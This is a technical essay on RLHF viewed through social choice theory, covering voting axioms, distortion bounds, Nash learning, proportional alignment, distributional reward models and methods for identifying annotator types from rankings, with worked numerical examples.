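For complete Plackett-Luce rankings, Alipour and Goyal find the same upper bound for Borda and for the *Copeland* rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. Choosing the most frequent first choice, as the best-of-K softmax does, has a distortion that grows with the number of responses until it reaches a limit exponential in β. With nine responses and β = 4.6, this distortion can already exceed Borda's upper bound of 4.7. Suppose 12% of annotators value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 88%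 value A at 0 and everything else at 1. The larger group splits its first choices among eight responses, so A narrowly gets the most, although every other response has more than seven times its average utility (0.88 against 0.12). Neither paper analyses the Plackett-Luce loss.

### Which voting axioms fail

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. Three of them matter here:

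- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers A to B, A ranks above B.
- *Condorcet consistency*: if there is a Condorcet winner, it ranks first.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.

When the scores can take any value and all pairs are equally common, the logistic loss satisfies Pareto optimality, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. It fails the two majority axioms on the coloured items. People can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If the three people who rank blue over red over green report blue, green, red instead, red's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and blue wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that near-copies of an existing response can change which response comes first.

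Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that even Pareto optimality fails if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof works with the two-camp example, after adding a near-copy of each response:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 |
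| C′ | −0.01 | 0.005 |

The 52% camp ranks the six responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the 48% camp ranks them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. Both camps prefer C′ to C. The logistic loss puts a weight of about 0.05 on the first feature, because the larger camp likes it, and almost no weight on the second. C′ has slightly less of the first feature than C, so C′ gets the lower score. The unanimous preference for C′ barely affects training, because the two responses are so similar that no reasonable weights would give them very different scores.

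Weights of 1 and 3 would reproduce the larger camp's whole ranking, so pairwise majority consistency fails too. The theorem covers every loss on score gaps that is convex and never rewards mistakes, including the hinge loss. It holds even though each annotator's ranking fits some set of weights. The theorem is less worrying for a network that can learn new features, since it could learn one that separates C from C′.

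Training on majority preferences instead of individual ones restores pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality with a linear reward. They design a variant of Copeland that treats unanimous preferences as constraints and satisfies both axioms. This variant guarantees only a ranking, so the gaps between its scores carry no information about utility.

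### Why RLHF might work anyway

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF does well in practice if it fails such basic axioms. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If every pair has exactly one label, each response's win rate against any other is either 0 or 1, so its Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it won. A response that beat all the others has the highest score, and if the labels contain no cycles, the scores reproduce the ranking the labels imply. Under this one-label assumption, the logistic loss satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

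The proof is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is a single person. If three different people from the two camps each label one pair, A wins both its comparisons only 27% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. The axioms then hold for the labels, but that is little evidence about the population. A network trained on many similar prompts also pools their labels to some extent, which may restore the Borda order. I would therefore treat the result as describing how RLHF handles its data rather than explaining why it succeeds.

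Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the result as one comparison. The logistic loss then follows the Copeland rule, and for full rankings it satisfies all three axioms. Like Duchi and colleagues' netting, this method needs several annotators per pair, but it ignores the size of the majority, so a 51% majority counts the same as a unanimous vote. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design a family of losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

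### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game instead of scoring single responses. Two players each choose a response, and the one annotators prefer wins. The solution is a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. Without a limit on drift, this is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture contains only that response, so the rule picks blue among the coloured items and Y among X, Y and Z. When the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle, each response gets a third of the probability.

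To use it, a developer needs the preference probability for any two responses the model might write, which usually means training a model that takes both as input. The method also does nothing for minorities. In the two-camp example, it always produces A, which 48% of annotators rank last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some of the links between these methods and social choice aren't yet settled practice.

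### Proportional alignment

A developer may instead want the model to produce each camp's favourite response in proportion to the camp's size. For complete rankings, Xiao and colleagues formalise this as *group preference matching*. They divide the annotators into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model, find the distribution of responses that matches each group, and average these distributions by group size. They prove that the result doesn't depend on how one draws the groups, and that ordinary RLHF doesn't always produce it. They suggest approximating this average with the share of annotators who rank each response first.

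| | X, Y, Z | Coloured items | Two camps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest logistic score, all pairs | X | Red | A |
| Nash learning | Y | Blue | A |
| Proportional to favourites | 50% X, 50% Y | 60% blue, 40% red | 52% A, 48% C |

Proportional alignment depends on how many people have each response as their favourite, and pairwise comparisons don't always determine this. Suppose 48% of people rank A over C over B, 48% rank B over C over A, and 4% rank A over B over C. Every pair still splits 52 to 48 in the same direction as it did with the two camps, but now 48% of people have B as their favourite and nobody has C. From pairwise data, a developer can conclude only that a response's share of favourites is no higher than its lowest win rate. With full rankings, she can count the first choices, as the best-of-K softmax in effect does.

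Proportionality can greatly reduce average utility. Alipour and Goyal show that picking a random annotator and returning her first choice has a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses. If the annotators in the two camps rate their first, second and third choices 10, 6 and 0, the proportional mixture averages 5.0, while always returning the compromise response B would average 6.

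### Distributional scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy keeps one model but gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and training fits:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

A wide distribution of scores for a response is a sign that hidden context may affect how people judge it. On HH-RLHF, differences between responses accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. This drop revealed the mixture even though the model had no labels showing which criterion applied.

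The developer can then rank responses cautiously, using a low percentile of each response's distribution. In a version that spreads probability over a fixed set of score values, using the 1st percentile instead of the mean cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%. Helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. In the mean-and-deviation version, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell by two percentage points.

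This method needs only ordinary anonymous pairs, so the impossibility results still apply to it, and its means aren't average utilities. An even split between A and B is consistent with equal means and any standard deviations, so that pair alone can't show whether people disagree about the two responses or everyone finds them equally good. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same person judges both responses. Using a low percentile for caution also penalises any response that a minority dislikes, including information about Pell Grants if enough users find it irritating.

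### Learning the average from agreement

A developer who knows each annotator's group can recover the average utility itself. Suppose one person from each of two equal groups judges A against B, and the first group's utility gap is d₁ and the second's is d₂. The odds that both prefer A rather than both prefer B are:

σ(d₁)σ(d₂) / (σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂)) = exp(d₁ + d₂)

The log-odds are therefore twice the average gap. Shirali and colleagues use this in a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous judgements. For X and Y, where the gaps are 5 and −6, unanimous judgements favour Y by the right amount, but the two groups agree only 0.9% of the time. The method discards all the other labels, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no consistent loss that trains the language model directly can use them.

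An experiment on HH-RLHF tested the method with three simulated groups of annotators, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Resampling the labels until all three groups agreed raised the reward model's agreement with the average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Fitting a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores would use all the labels, but requires enough data to learn every group's utility.

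## Can rankings of several responses separate the annotators' utilities?

Developers often don't know which group each annotator belongs to. Full rankings can partly make up for this, because each one contains several judgements by the same person.

Imagine two populations ranking the three replies to the grieving user. In one, half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. In the other, everyone ranks at random. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't tell them apart, however many the developer collects. Full rankings can:

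| | Opposed camps | Opposed camps with noise | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B over C | 50% | 26% | 17% |
| C over B over A | 50% | 26% | 17% |
| Each of the other four rankings | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| First response wins, for any pair | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the noisy column, each annotator follows a Plackett-Luce model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in her camp's order. The noise weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it.

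Training with the Plackett-Luce loss uses these rankings but discards most of their information about the camps, because it produces only one score per response. For the opposed camps without noise, the fit slightly favours B, as shown earlier. A population that shared a single utility and slightly preferred B would produce the same fit.

The loss can even be the same for populations whose pairwise preferences differ. With three responses, the average Plackett-Luce loss depends only on how often each response takes each place. When three equal groups form a preference cycle, as in the first section, each response takes each place equally often, as with random rankings. The average loss is therefore the same in both cases at every set of scores, although only the cycle produces two-thirds majorities on every pair.

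### Why a third option helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies annotators whose utilities are weighted sums of known features, such as relevance and style. The weights vary from person to person, and the developer wants to learn their distribution. Suppose half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the negatives of those weights. If the utility gap between two responses is d for the first half, it is −d for the second. The preference probability across all annotators is then the average of σ(d) and σ(−d), which is 0.5 whatever the weights are. Even with infinitely many annotators, one comparison from each therefore can't reveal the weights.

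A single choice among three responses can separate the annotators' utilities. Suppose half the annotators value A at 2 more than B and C, and the other half value it at 2 less. A wins half its pairwise comparisons, as it would if annotators chose at random. But when annotators choose among all three, the first half pick A 79% of the time and the second half 6%, for an average of 43%, compared with 33% under random choice.

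The reason is clearest for small utility gaps. If A's utility is d above that of the other options, which are equally good, the chance of choosing A is:

- Against one other option: 1/2 + d/4 − d³/48 + …
- Against two other options: 1/3 + 2d/9 + d²/27 + …

The first formula has only odd powers of d, so its average over annotators depends on the mean gap but not on the mean squared gap, which measures how much people differ. The second formula includes d², so its average does depend on the mean squared gap.

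The general theorem comes from economists (Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, 2012), and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. The theorem requires at least three options, and features that vary freely in every direction around a point where all the options are alike. The responses an annotator sees must not depend on her weights. The distribution of weights also can't have very heavy tails, a condition that normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet.

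These conditions are demanding. Chatbot users write their own prompts, so what they see does depend on what they care about. The theorem also assumes that the same weights apply to every prompt, which is why one choice per person can provide so much information. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to utilities that aren't linear in known features.

### How many types, and how many responses?

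Without shared features, the developer must rely on rankings of the same responses. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) assumes that annotators belong to k types, each with its own Plackett-Luce utilities. Such a mixture is *identifiable* if no other mixture of k or fewer types produces the same ranking probabilities.

Three responses aren't always enough for two types. In this example, all annotators value B and C equally, at 0:

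| Population | Share of annotators | Chance of ranking A first | Utility of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 50% | 20% | −0.69 |
| One | 50% | 80% | 2.08 |
| Two | 30% | 8% | −1.75 |
| Two | 70% | 68% | 1.45 |

In both populations, A comes first in 50% of rankings, second in 22% and third in 28%, and B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings has the same frequency in both. But A's average utility is 0.69 in the first population and 0.49 in the second, and the camp that likes A makes up 50% of annotators in the first and 70% in the second. Rankings of three responses can therefore show that annotators disagree without showing what each camp's utilities are.

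Zhao and colleagues prove that full rankings of four or more responses always determine a mixture of two types. They also prove that for k types, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses leave some populations undetermined. A weaker guarantee, *generic* identifiability, allows exceptions that have probability zero when utilities and shares are drawn at random.

| Responses ranked | Types guaranteed, apart from rare exceptions | Types that some populations leave undetermined |
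| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 6 | 2 | 4 or more |
| 9 | up to 6 | 5 or more |
| 10 | up to 24 | 6 or more |

These limits are easy to overlook. An earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither guarantee covers this case, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

Annotators may also report only part of a ranking. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that an ordered top three out of four or more responses is enough to determine every mixture of two types, as is an ordered top two combined with pairwise comparisons. An ordered top two alone isn't enough, and neither are rankings of three responses at a time.

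*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous pairwise comparisons among five or more responses determine almost every mixture of two Bradley-Terry types. The equal, opposed camps are one of the exceptions. Four responses are too few because they give only six preference probabilities for seven unknowns: three utility gaps for each type, and the share of annotators who belong to the first type. Five responses give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Chidambaram and colleagues' subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", which is right if annotators' utilities can follow any distribution, but too strong if there are exactly two types.

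Populations close to an exception are still very hard to separate in practice. If 52% of annotators belong to one camp and the other 48% have exactly opposite utilities, every preference probability is within two percentage points of 50%. We can only infer the camps' utilities from the small differences between these probabilities. Estimating one probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 250,000 comparisons.

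### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm, EM-DPO, uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing each annotator's type and fitting a model to each type:

1. Give each type an equal share of the population and its own copy of the language model.
2. For each annotator, multiply a type's share by the probability that its model gives to each of her choices. Rescale the results for all the types so that they sum to 1. These are her probabilities of belonging to each type.
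3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities. Train its model with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by her probability of belonging to that type.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Suppose annotators are split equally between two types, and one type picks A from three responses with probability 67%, while the other does so with probability 9%. An annotator who picks A belongs to the first type with probability 88%. If she then makes a second choice that also has probability 67% for the first type and 9% for the other, this rises to 98%.

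If the copies stayed identical, every annotator would be equally likely to belong to each type, and training would never separate the annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from groups found by a simpler clustering method. The result can depend on these starting groups, and the algorithm may stop at a poor solution.

They tested EM-DPO on simulated users who chose phrases that suited their personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the three personalities were exact opposites, with 30% of users each. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the trained models ranked phrases correctly for each personality:

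| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models remained far less accurate than those trained with known types. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since picking the best of three phrases gives two comparisons. The test also used whichever trained model suited each personality best, which favours methods that train several models. When Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of types, they chose four, although they had created only three.

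### Matching frequencies

Moment methods estimate the types' utilities and shares from how often certain events occur, such as "A first, B second" or "A above C", without guessing any annotator's type. The developer writes each event's probability as a function of the utilities and shares, then uses least squares to find the values that best fit the observed frequencies. For two types and four responses, one of Zhao and Xia's versions fits seven unknowns to 17 frequencies.

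They prove that this version converges to the true utilities as the data grow, provided no response's weight gets arbitrarily close to zero. It needs only one pass through the data. In simulations with two types and ten responses, it was much faster on large datasets than a method based on expectation-maximisation. On full rankings, it was also more accurate than Zhao and colleagues' earlier moment method, which uses only the top three places.

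But a moment method needs many rankings of the same responses to estimate the frequencies. EM-DPO can combine data from different prompts because its language models generalise between them.

### Knowing who made each judgement

An annotator identifier, even an anonymous number, links one person's judgements across prompts. With enough varied comparisons from each person, a developer can estimate everyone's utilities separately without rankings. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if utilities are linear in known features, each person must judge at least as many different pairs as there are features. Their proof also assumes that the developer knows each person's exact preference probability for each pair, which would require asking about the same pair many times. Estimating each person's utilities separately is rarely practical if the features come from a language model's last hidden layer,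 because there may be thousands of them.

If annotators have something in common, each can make fewer comparisons. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) groups people by their net wins, the number of times a person preferred each item minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C has net wins of 1, 0 and −1, while someone with the opposite preferences has −1, 0 and 1. The method then fits one set of utilities per group, so each person needs to make only a few comparisons. *One for All* (2022) instead assumes that everyone measures the similarity of items in the same way but has a different ideal item. It works out how many items and comparisons per person are enough to recover the shared similarity measure and each person's ideal item.

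Identifiers help only if the groups disagree enough on the questions asked. In another test of EM-DPO, 1,500 simulated users from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy across the countries, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Training a separate model on each country's data reached 74.0%, so there was little to gain from finding the groups.

### Asking twice, or allowing no answer

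An even split may also hide people who have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate this from noise or from lasting disagreement. Two additional kinds of question can:

| Cause of a 50–50 split | Same person gives different answers when asked twice | Two people give different answers | Person declines to choose, if allowed |
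| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed camps | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Noisy choices | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Real populations can mix all three causes. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement with τ, the variance between people in their chance of picking A minus their chance of picking B. τ is twice the difference between the two disagreement rates in the table. It is 1 for the opposed camps and 0 for the other two populations. With anonymous forced choices, a 52–48 split is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.998.

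The distinction matters because a developer can average out noise, but lasting disagreement may call for personalisation, and a lack of preference may call for a clearer question. In simulations with up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 questions that annotators could leave unanswered, only the two together reliably identified the right response. The theoretical guarantee is much more conservative and would require about 9,000 repeated pairs for a single question in the same setting.

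Repeating a question separates noise from lasting disagreement only if the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the person's lasting preference. An annotator who remembers her first answer may repeat it, which makes noise look like lasting disagreement. τ also describes only a single pair, so it doesn't show whether the people who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer B to C. A full ranking from each annotator does show this, but not whether she would give the same ranking on another day.

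### Few annotators rank the same responses

A developer usually has only one ranking per prompt, and a single ranking of A over B over C could come from either the opposed camps or the random population. If the camps make no mistakes, five rankings of the same replies are usually enough to distinguish the camps from the random population, because five random rankings would all fit a pair of opposite orderings only about 1% of the time. With the noisy camps in the first table, a developer needs about 60 rankings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to estimate each camp's utilities.

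Most developers would rather collect 60 rankings on 60 different prompts. To find types in such data, they must assume that the same types exist across prompts, as EM-DPO does. That is plausible for closely related questions, but someone's view on religious comfort may not predict whether she likes long answers. Every unrelated two-way disagreement doubles the number of types, so ten such disagreements produce 1,024 types. The guarantee for full rankings of nine responses covers at most six types.
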